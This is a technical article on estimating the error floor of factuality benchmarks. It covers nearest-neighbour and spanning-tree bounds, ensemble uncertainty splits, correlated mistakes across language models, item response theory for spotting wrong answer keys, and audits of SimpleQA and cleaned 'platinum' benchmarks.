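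Suppose a test has 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims, and 180 of the tree's 999 links join a supported claim to an unsupported one. Then D is 1 − (2 × 180)/1,000 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the Bayes error lies between (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.10 and (1 − 0.64)/2 = 0.18.

This is exactly the bracket that a nearest-neighbour error of 0.18 gives. At any point, η = pf/(pf + qg), so D is the average of (2η − 1)², which equals 1 − 4η(1 − η). The upper end, (1 − D)/2, is therefore the average of 2η(1 − η), the same quantity that the nearest-neighbour error measures. So when the two methods agree, they don't confirm each other the way independent methods would.

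These figures can be misleading when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose 900 claims are supported, 100 are unsupported, and the features are pure noise. On average, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the links will join different classes, which gives the same D and the same bracket. The Bayes error is then 10%, which a classifier can reach by calling every claim supported. An evaluator should compare the bracket with the share of the rarer class before concluding that the features help separate the classes.

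### The Bhattacharyya bound

An older bound uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC, which is the average of 2√(η(1 − η)):

(1 − √(1 − BC²))/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ BC/2

Here are both brackets for two ways of spreading the same overall ambiguity across items:

| Items | True Bayes error | Spanning tree or nearest neighbour | Bhattacharyya |
|---|---|---|---|
| All split 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
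| 64% certain, 36% evenly split | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.18 |

Berisha and colleagues prove that when the classes are equally common, the Bhattacharyya bracket is never narrower than the other bracket. It remains popular because it has a simple formula for many standard distributions, such as the normal, but this helps little with text embeddings, which don't follow a known distribution.

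They also tested the upper bounds on two simulated problems with eight features, where the true Bayes errors were 10% and 1.9%. With 1,000 points, the spanning-tree bound averaged 16.5% on the first problem and 1.94% on the second. The Bhattacharyya bounds, which they calculated from the exact distributions, were 22% and 4.7%. On the second problem, the spanning-tree bound varied by about 0.29 percentage points from run to run, so in many runs it must have been below the true error.

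### How much data the bounds need

The guarantees hold only as the number of items grows without limit. With few items, the nearest neighbour may be far away and have a quite different η.

Moon, Hero and Delouille (2015), in *Meta Learning of Bounds on the Bayes Classifier Error*, simulated two classes with five features. The estimated lower bounds often exceeded the true Bayes error with 50 items per class, but the problem was much smaller with 150. In simulations with 1,000 items per class, the lower bounds exceeded the true error more often for ten features than for one.

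In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat (2025) aimed for a 95% confidence range narrower than five percentage points. Nearest-neighbour estimates were much more accurate than spanning-tree estimates or kernel density estimates, which build a smoothed density for each class. Even so, reaching the target took at least 1,000 items per class, and 2,500 per class with only four features.

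A text embedding can have more than 3,000 numbers. Many of them are correlated, so the effective number of features is smaller, but it's surely more than four. A factuality test with 1,000 questions is small by this standard.

### Estimating the Bayes error itself

A bracket from 0.10 to 0.18 is often too wide to be useful. Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, try to estimate the Bayes error directly. Around each item, they count the neighbours of each class within a fixed distance. They use these counts to estimate U, the ratio of the first class's density to the second's at that point. For two equally common classes, the Bayes error is half the average of min(1, U) over the items of the second class.

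The distance is hard to choose because a large one mixes in items with a different U and a small one leaves too few neighbours to count. *Multivariate f-Divergence Estimation With Confidence* (Moon and Hero, 2014) describes how the accuracy of simple estimates of this kind depends exponentially on the number of features. At the rate Noshad and colleagues prove for a single distance, halving the typical error with ten features takes about 2,000 times as much data.

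Both papers compute the estimate with several neighbourhood sizes and combine the results with weights that cancel most of the bias. For example, suppose there is one feature and the bias in U is proportional to the distance. If U is 0.30 at a distance of 1 and 0.40 at a distance of 2, the weights 2 and −1 give 2 × 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.20, the value at a distance of zero. With the right weights, halving the typical error takes only four times as much data, however many features there are.

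This result has demanding conditions. The method needs more distances than there are features, and densities smooth enough to differentiate at least as many times as there are features. Nobody can check that for real text or images. (Anyone implementing these methods should also take the spanning-tree bounds from Berisha and colleagues. Noshad and colleagues restate the lower one without the factor of ½ on the square root, which would give −0.3 in the example above.)

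Noshad and colleagues applied their method to MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and estimated a Bayes error of 0.14%. The best classifier in their comparison had an error of 0.21%. A later one reached 0.13%, which is below the estimated floor, but the difference is only one image in a test set of 10,000, so it doesn't refute the estimate. However, another method estimated the floor for MNIST at 0.011%, less than a tenth as high.

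That second figure comes from Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*. They fitted a normalizing flow to each of 11 image datasets. A normalizing flow is a model that turns simple clouds of points into realistic images through a reversible transformation. This leaves the Bayes error unchanged, so they could calculate it exactly for the simple clouds and get the Bayes error of the generated images, which approximate the original data.

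On 6 of the 11 datasets, existing classifiers had errors below the estimated floor. Most of the gaps were small, but for CIFAR-10 the estimate was 2.46% and the best achieved error was 0.3%. Theisen and colleagues suspect that the flow had too few training images for CIFAR-10. They point out that there is no obvious way to tell how close the flow's Bayes error is to that of the real data. A more modest use of the estimates is to rank datasets by difficulty, which they did fairly well. Theisen and colleagues knew of no significant work that had fitted such models to labelled text.

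### Testing the estimators with added noise

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, devised the noise test that Ushio and colleagues later applied to soft labels. The test replaces a share ρ of the labels with labels chosen at random. If the original Bayes error is B and there are L labels, the new Bayes error is

B + ρ × (1 − 1/L − B)

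The Bayes error B is unknown, but it can't be higher than the error of the best existing classifier. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with positive and negative labels, that error was 3.79%. Replacing 20% of the labels at random must therefore put the Bayes error between 10% and 13%, so an estimate of 18% is too high. Renggli and colleagues repeated this at noise levels from 0 to 100% and scored each estimator by how far its estimates fell outside the possible range. A perfect estimator scores 0, and guessing labels at random scores 1.

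They tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three text datasets. These are some of the scores for lower bounds, each with the features and settings that suited the method best:

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | Spanning tree | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
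| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| SST2 (film review sentences) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree methods did well on images and much worse on text. Nearly all of their error on text was overshoot, meaning that their "lower bounds" were above the highest value the Bayes error could take. The third text dataset, Yelp reviews, is a weak test because the best classifier's error is 27.8%, which leaves a wide range of possible values for the Bayes error.

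The text features date from 2021 or earlier, and today's best embeddings would probably give lower scores. Renggli and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the features and expect it to shrink as features improve. Their label noise was also completely random, so a good score doesn't show that an estimator can detect label errors that follow a pattern.

### How the choice of features raises the floor

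Cherubin states that no transformation of the data can lower the Bayes error. Embedding the text is one such transformation, and it can discard details that determine the label. The floor for a classifier given only the embedding is therefore at least as high as the floor for a model given the text.

With enough data, the upper end of the bracket is still valid for a model that reads the text, but the lower end isn't, because it applies only to classifiers that use the embedding. So an evaluator who reports 0.10 as the least possible error may be describing a weakness of the embedding.

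Suppose a document gives 1931 as the year a theatre opened. One claim gives the same year and another gives 1913. The claims have nearly the same embedding but opposite labels, so an embedding-based estimate treats them as hard to separate, even though a reader with the document can tell them apart immediately.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) found a similar effect in detectors that check whether documents support a response. The test set, HaluEval, pairs correct answers with plausible false ones that ChatGPT wrote. When Sinha set embedding-based detectors to catch about 95% of the false answers, they also flagged 100% of the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini, given the same material, flagged only 7% of the correct answers.

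The language model caught only 67% of the false answers, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But Sinha estimates that even with a threshold that caught a similar share, the embeddings would have flagged about 78% of the correct answers. The language model was right 80% of the time overall, so the error floor for a detector that reads the text is at most about 20%, apart from sampling error. Sinha's detectors reduced the embeddings to a single similarity score, so a classifier that used the full embeddings might have done better.

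The same method produced no false alarms when Sinha created the false answers by swapping in answers to other questions. An evaluator who checks features only on artificial mistakes like these could easily conclude that the features are good enough.

Keeping all the information doesn't solve the problem either. Cherubin estimated how well an eavesdropper could tell which of 100 web pages someone was visiting from the timing, size and direction of encrypted packets. The estimated floor was higher with the full record of packet times and sizes than with a smaller set of chosen features. The true Bayes error can't be higher with the full record, because the features are computed from it. But with only 9,000 examples, nearest neighbours in the full record were too far apart to give a good estimate.

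An evaluator can reasonably try several embeddings and keep the one that gives the lowest estimate. Renggli and colleagues found that this choice was close to the best available for the nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree methods. The evaluator should then compare the upper end with the error of the best model tested, because an upper end of 18% adds no information if a strong model gets only 6% wrong.

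### What this means for factuality tests

These methods work best when there are a few fixed labels and the features describe everything the model may use. When the task is to check whether a document supports a claim, the features should describe both the claim and the document. If they describe only the claim, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are close neighbours with opposite labels, so the estimated floor is high even though it is settled which claim is true.

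The nearest-neighbour estimate is even less reliable for open questions. The closest question to "In what year did the Harrow Lane Theatre open?" might be the same question about the Harrow Lane Library. The two answers will usually differ, even though neither question is ambiguous. On a test made of such questions, the nearest-neighbour error would be close to 100%, and so would the estimated floor.

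How a dataset was built can also break the method. If its writers made each false claim by changing one word of a true one, the nearest neighbour of many claims will have the opposite label. The nearest-neighbour error can then exceed 50% on a balanced two-label test, and the formula for the lower end requires the square root of a negative number. Cherubin then sets the square root to zero, which is sensible when random variation is the cause. Here it would give a floor of 50% for claims that anyone with the documents could judge.

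Label errors that follow a pattern have the opposite effect. If random slips affect 4% of the labels on otherwise clear items, neighbours disagree 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7% of the time, and the bracket is 4% to 7.7%. Suppose instead that the 4% are all claims with rounded figures, which the annotators wrongly marked as unsupported. If the features group these claims together, their neighbours have the same wrong label, and the estimated floor is close to zero. A model that judged every claim correctly would still have a measured error of 4%.

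## What agreement and disagreement among models can show

Disagreement among language models can mean that a question is ambiguous or that the models don't know the answer, and agreement can mean that they are right or that they have learned the same mistake. Their answers therefore can't simply stand in for human votes when estimating a benchmark's error floor. If they could, almost any team could make the estimate, because models can label a benchmark many times for much less than human annotators would charge.

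### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question. The usual way to split its uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how widely probabilities are spread. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p. A certain answer has 0 bits, an even choice between two answers has 1, and an even spread over eight answers has 3. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities, and the entropy of that average has two parts:

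entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information measures how far the ensemble members' predictions differ from their average, and it is zero when all the predictions are the same. By convention, the average of the members' entropies estimates irreducible uncertainty, and the mutual information estimates reducible uncertainty.

Suppose two models judge whether a claim is true:

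| | Model 1, P(true) | Model 2, P(true) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of opposite answers | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Both undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Both pairs have an average prediction of 0.5 and a total uncertainty of one bit. The formula counts the first pair's bit as reducible, because more evidence should change at least one model's prediction. It counts the second pair's bit as irreducible, because both models already predict 0.5.

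This makes sense for models that have all seen enough coin flips to settle on 50/50, because more flips wouldn't improve their predictions. The theory treats an ensemble's members as samples of the models that the training data could support, so they should differ wherever the data leave a question open. Language models from different developers don't fit this description well. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, acknowledge that such ensembles only approximate what the theory requires.

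Even a correct split would give amounts in bits, not error rates. A two-label item with 0.47 bits of real ambiguity has an error floor of 10%, while one with 1 bit has a floor of 50%.

### A spread of guesses about a settled fact

Suppose an evaluator asks three models for the birthday of an obscure engraver, and the date was not in any of their training data. Each model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. The average member entropy is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and the mutual information is zero, so the formula counts all of the uncertainty as irreducible. But the question has a single answer, recorded in the parish register, and a model trained on that register would answer correctly.

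The even odds here reflect a lack of knowledge, as with the unfamiliar Swahili word, rather than chance, as with the coin flip. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance. The three models have the same gap in their knowledge, so they don't diverge, and mutual information doesn't reveal the gap.

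Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use a different split, which compares the model's probabilities p with the true distribution of answers p\*:

total uncertainty = entropy of p\* + divergence of p from p\*

The first term is irreducible, and the second is the model's own error. For the birthday, p\* puts all its probability on one date, so the first term is zero and the second is 8.5 bits. If the question were which day a fair lottery will draw, p\* would give every day the same probability, and the second term would be zero for the same prediction. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's probabilities can distinguish such cases.

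The ensemble formula can also make the opposite mistake. One question from Tomov and colleagues asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. If three models are each certain of a different component, the mutual information is 1.58 bits, and the formula counts all of it as reducible even though no model has anything to learn. Tomov and colleagues estimate p\* from how often Wikipedia states each fact, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The ensemble's even split is within 0.01 bits of that distribution.

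The entropy of p\* isn't an error floor either. In this example, the entropy is nearly 1.6 bits, but the error floor is zero if the answer key accepts all three components.

### Tests on questions of known ambiguity

Researchers often measure a single model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times. Semantic entropy, in the form Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, is a common starting point. It groups sampled answers that mean the same thing, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count as one answer, and takes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers say 1931, two say 1928 and one says 1935, the semantic entropy is about 1.16 bits. The measure is not designed to separate ambiguity from ignorance.

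Tomov and colleagues show why such scores work well on questions with exactly one right answer. If the model spreads its probability widely, the right answer can't have much of it, so high entropy guarantees a large error. Low entropy usually means a small error if the model is good on average, but it can mean a confident mistake. Neither rule holds when a question has several right answers.

They tested this with six open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often a score is higher for whichever of two questions has the larger model error, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

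| Questions | Semantic entropy | Mutual information of a three-model ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one answer expected) | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.87 |
| AmbigQA\* (several answers) | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| MAQA\* (several answers) | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores were worse than chance, with higher uncertainty going along with smaller error.

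*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) estimates, using labels from a language model, that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. These questions probably make the contrast in the table too small. In the paper's tests, error rates rose steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but varied little with it on ambiguous ones. One ambiguous question asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite on the continents and mafic rock under the oceans.

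Vashurin and colleagues tested the ensemble formula on 1,141 ambiguous and 830 unambiguous questions, using two ensembles of separately fine-tuned Gemma models and one of four models from different developers. The "irreducible" part did no better than chance at identifying the ambiguous questions, with scores of 0.49 to 0.51. But it predicted the ensemble's wrong answers on the unambiguous questions fairly well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.84, so it mostly measured the models' lack of knowledge.

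Vashurin and colleagues propose adding a third term to the standard formula. A language model rewrites each question in five more specific ways, and the new term measures how much the answers change between versions. This term detected ambiguous questions better than the standard formula did, though not very well, with scores of 0.60 to 0.67. The part they still call irreducible predicted errors on unambiguous questions with scores of 0.72 to 0.81. A question with one meaning and one answer should have almost no irreducible uncertainty, so this part too seems to consist largely of ignorance.

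Ambiguity doesn't always cause models to disagree. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. Three open models rarely asked for the missing detail. They nearly always chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. If all the models in a panel choose the same interpretation, the question will look unambiguous.

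### Shared mistakes

If a question has exactly one right answer, two models that answer differently can't both be right, so disagreement puts a lower bound on their errors. If they disagree on 18% of such questions, their error rates against the truth add up to at least 18%, and the average is at least 9%. This bound applies to the models' errors, not to the floor. Agreement gives no such bound, because both models can give the same wrong answer.

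Language models learn from much the same web pages, books and encyclopedias, so one would expect them to share some mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

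Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same error. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 100 four-option questions, and on 20 of them the key is wrong and both models are right. If the models choose wrong options at random on the other 80, they agree on about 27 of those, which makes about 47 of the 100 in total. More accurate models give the true answer more often, so wrong keys could also explain part of why shared errors rise with accuracy.

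The effect of shared errors depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how strongly the errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for false claims. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

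If two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 6.3% of the false claims. This share rises to 13% if their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, and to 11.1% if ρ = 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, when they used one type of simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Choosing models from different families helped only a little in their data, lowering the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly.

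The study also used the models' written verdicts, after correcting for a tendency to answer "yes". Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions can reveal some of these errors without an answer key. If both models accept the claim that 61 is less than 72 and also the opposite claim, they share an error. This check showed that at least 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false, but it can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

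A model's agreement with itself can be just as misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all questions, so high agreement was hardly informative. Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong compared with 42% overall. Newer models would surely make fewer errors on these questions, but their agreement could still reflect a shared mistake.

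All this makes it risky to use model votes in the direct estimator of the Bayes error, because the models aren't independent annotators. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine frontier models acting as judges supply only about two votes' worth of independent information. Shared mistakes also limit majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

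At least one of the models matched the key on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the floor is at most 1.6%, because a model can match a wrong key by guessing. If 67 models guess at random on a four-option question, the chance that none of them picks the option in the key is about four in a billion, whether or not the key is correct. So a multiple-choice test can have many wrong keys even if some model matches the key on every question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that the share of questions that all the models got wrong was close to zero on the multiple-choice version of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but clearly above zero when the models had to write their own answers.

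### Finding wrong keys with item response theory

The pattern of right and wrong marks across many models is more informative than how much the models agree. On a sound question, stronger models should match the answer key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's properties together.

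Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. To reduce duplication, they kept only models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were not too similar. They then dropped 137 items with tied or invalid majority answers and 1,685 on which every text-generating model gave the same answer, leaving 19,164. They inspected by hand the 27 dropped items on which all those models contradicted the answer key.

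For each item, they fitted a curve with four parameters:

P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) × 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The parameter a controls how sharply the curve changes with ability. The lower limit, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, often by guessing. The upper limit, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. For a clear question with a correct key, d should be close to 1.

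Because wrong keys could distort the ability estimates, Land and Bikel first estimated abilities from 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better, with d fixed at 1. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted every item separately.

The fitted value of d wasn't a good enough guide by itself. It was above 0.999 for 12,357 items, so it couldn't be used to rank them, and the fitting procedure sometimes settled on a poor solution. One item with a wrong key got d = 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious. So they fitted each item twice more, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and compared how well the two curves fit the answers.

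Here is what the two curves give for an invented four-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25:

| Chance of matching the key | Weak model (θ = −2) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| d = 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | below 0.01 |

Suppose the weak model matches the key and the other two don't. The probability of this pattern is about 0.13% under the first curve (0.26 × 0.37 × 0.013) and 21% under the second. The answers are about 160 times more likely if more able models are less likely to match the key. The real procedure fits a, b and c separately under each hypothesis and scores the item by the difference in average log-likelihood per model. A positive score marks the item as suspicious.

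Positive scores were given to 874 items. Excluding items marked subjective in the reference labels, 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items had wrong keys. A simpler ranking, by how often the ten most capable models missed the key, reached 91.5%. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler rule, which flags an item when two models both confidently contradict the key.

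The 95% figure depends largely on a model's judgement. Reviewing about 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and decide whether each key was right. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel, but removing it hardly changed the ranking. GPT-5.4 and the other strong models could still share a misconception that would lead both the panel and the judge to reject a correct key. People who reviewed the top-ranked items confirmed many errors but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

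A low d can also occur because the item is ambiguous or too hard for every model tested. On some hard questions, weak models guess at random and match the key about a quarter of the time, while stronger models all choose the same plausible wrong option. The resulting curve falls with ability even though the key is correct. Six of the 165 GPQA items had positive scores. Because experts wrote and validated that test, Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms. They didn't check these keys independently, so some of the six could be real errors. A high score is a reason for human review, not for changing the key automatically.

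There is less evidence about factual questions than one might expect from the headline numbers. About 70% of the items ask which of several responses is better, and only 32 of the 874 flagged items come from the science and mathematics tests. None of the seven benchmarks consists of short questions about obscure facts, on which strong models may well share a popular misconception.

The share of flagged items is also a poor estimate of how many items are faulty. According to GPT-5.4's labels, about 710 of the flagged items (81%) were mislabelled or subjective. The rate among unflagged items was only 3%, but there are so many of them that this comes to roughly 550 more. Counting only the flagged items would miss over 40% of the faulty ones.

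A team with fewer models can still use the method, with some loss of precision. Of the 100 highest-scoring items, 98% had wrong keys when the full panel was used, 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, and 71% with seven. With seven models, simply counting how many missed the key did slightly better, at 75%.

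## Auditing the answer key of a factuality benchmark

A panel of models can flag suspicious entries in an answer key, but someone has to check them against sources to find out which are wrong. Auditors do this for part of a benchmark and use the results to estimate how many faulty items the whole benchmark contains. Audits of the same benchmark have produced very different estimates, mostly because the auditors chose their questions differently or disagreed about what counts as a fault.

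### The procedure

A basic audit has five steps.

1. Draw items at random from the whole benchmark, including those that models get right.
2. Ask experts to answer the questions with access to sources but without seeing the key. An expert who sees "1931" first will tend to look for pages that confirm it.
3. Compare the experts' answers with the key and pass every mismatch to an adjudicator, who reads the sources without knowing which answer came from the key.
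4. Sort the items into sound, mislabelled and ambiguous.
5. Check some of the matching answers too, preferably against sources that the key's writers didn't use, because an expert and a key can share a mistake.

Here is how the sorting might go for the invented question about the year in which the Harrow Lane Theatre opened:

| Verdict | What the adjudicator finds | Mark for a model that knows everything | Repair |
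|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The theatre opened in 1931 and the key has 1931 | Right | None |
| Mislabelled | The theatre opened in 1931 and the key has 1913 | Wrong | Correct the key |
| Ambiguous | The first play ran in 1931, the ceremony was in 1932, and the key has 1932 | Depends on which year it gives | Reword the question, accept both years or drop it |

An item with a wrong key adds a full error to the floor, while an ambiguous item adds only the chance that a well-informed answer differs from the key. Suppose auditors check 1,000 items and find 10 with wrong keys and 20 with two equally defensible answers. These faulty items make up 3% of the benchmark but raise the floor by only (10 + 20 × 0.5)/1,000, or 2 percentage points.

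A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the answer key's error rate. If auditors find 6 faulty items among 200, the rate is 3% and its 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. They would need around 1,100 items to narrow the interval to about one percentage point either side. At four minutes per item, the average for annotators in *Verifying the Verifiers*, two experts who each check every item would need almost 150 hours in total, and obscure facts may well take longer.

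### SimpleQA's own check

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Google researchers later used to make SimpleQA Verified. One annotator wrote each question and its answer and linked to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched, the sources came from at least two websites, and the second annotator considered the answer indisputable and unlikely to change.

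To estimate how many faults remained, the researchers had a third annotator answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, and the researchers examined all 56 by hand.

| Reason for the mark | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The annotator gave only part of the answer | 7 |
| The annotator contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
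| The question or key had a real fault | 28 |

The 28 real faults give a rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 4.0%. Accepting the grader's 5.6% without checking it would have doubled the estimate.

Most of the faults were ambiguities and conflicts between sources. For example, one question about the distance between two cities didn't specify driving or flying distance. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year had two right answers.

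A check like this misses some faults. The researchers examined only the 56 rejected answers, so their estimate relies on the grader having been right to accept the other 944. All three annotators could also have copied the same mistake from Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

If a question has two equally popular answers, the third annotator has an even chance of choosing the one in the key, and the audit then misses the ambiguity. But a model with complete factual knowledge would have the same chance of matching the key. The 2.8% is therefore a better estimate of how much the key adds to the error floor than of the share of faulty questions.

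### Why SimpleQA Verified lost more questions

Haas and colleagues removed a much larger share of questions when they made SimpleQA Verified. They first dropped near-duplicates and questions whose sources restrict how AI companies use their pages. After they also balanced the topics, 1,218 questions remained. They then compared the original reference pages with answers from several models that could search the web.

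The audit removed 101 questions without numeric answers because the wording was clearly ambiguous or the sources gave different answers. Where possible, it corrected the key instead. For numeric questions, it required every source to be within 5% of the key, which removed another 44. In total, it removed 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 12%, not counting those whose keys were corrected.

Part of the gap between 12% and 2.8% comes from wider criteria. Suppose three reputable pages say that a theatre opened in 1931, a fourth says 1932, and the answer key has 1931. SimpleQA's third annotator would probably have answered 1931, and the question would have counted as sound, but Haas and colleagues could have removed it because its sources disagreed.

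The other likely reason is how they chose questions. When several questions shared a source, were very similar or belonged to an overrepresented category, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This kept the test difficult, but a wrong key also causes correct answers to be marked incorrect, so faulty questions were more likely to be kept.

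If b is the share of faulty items, m is the share of sound items that models miss, and models always miss the faulty ones, then

share of missed items that are faulty = b/(b + (1 − b)m)

Take 1,000 items of which 3% are faulty, and models that miss 20% of the sound ones. They miss all 30 faulty items and 194 of the 970 sound ones, so 30 of 224 missed items are faulty, or 13%. The concentration grows as models improve:

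| Sound items that models miss | Missed items that are faulty, if 3% of all items are |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 1% | 76% |

In practice, models sometimes match a faulty key. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when the 145 questions were removed. Because it attempted nearly every question, its F1 is almost the same as its accuracy. The change therefore implies that it had matched the key on at least about a third of the removed questions. If models miss only two thirds of faulty items, the 13% in the example falls to about 9%.

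Selection alone probably doesn't explain the gap, and the wider criteria probably account for much of it. Selection would turn 2.8% into 12% only if the three models together missed about 21% of the sound questions. But GPT-4o alone failed to answer 62% of SimpleQA correctly in Wei and colleagues' tests, and models tend to miss the same obscure facts. The preference for missed questions also applied only where there was a choice.

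SimpleQA's original annotators followed a similar rule. They could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. An annotator who mistyped the theatre's date as 1913 might have seen 1931 in all four answers, marked them wrong and kept the question. The second annotator's independent answer was the main protection against this.

### Using models to find more faults

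Auditors who want to repair a benchmark need to find its faulty items as well as estimate their number. Reading every item is often impractical, so they can use models' answers to select items for human review. They can flag an item when a single model's answer is marked wrong, or when the item response curve falls with ability, meaning that stronger models are less likely to match the answer key.

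Vendrow and colleagues used the simple version to make their cleaned test samples, which they call "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions, such as one about cows that mentions ten stalls at first and twenty later. They also removed "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which an annotator had made by changing "is" to "isn't".

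The effect on measured errors varied widely:

| Sample | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

So about half of the GSM8K errors were real model errors. One kind involved rounding. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that 4,422 students would fill exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

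The people who clean a benchmark make mistakes too. A hundred of Vendrow and colleagues' mathematics questions also appear in MMLU-Redux, which other experts checked by hand. The two teams' labels agreed on all but one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Sampling the items that models did not flag

Vendrow and colleagues point out that their method gives only a lower bound on the number of faults. Nobody inspects an item if every model's answer matches the key, even when the key is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

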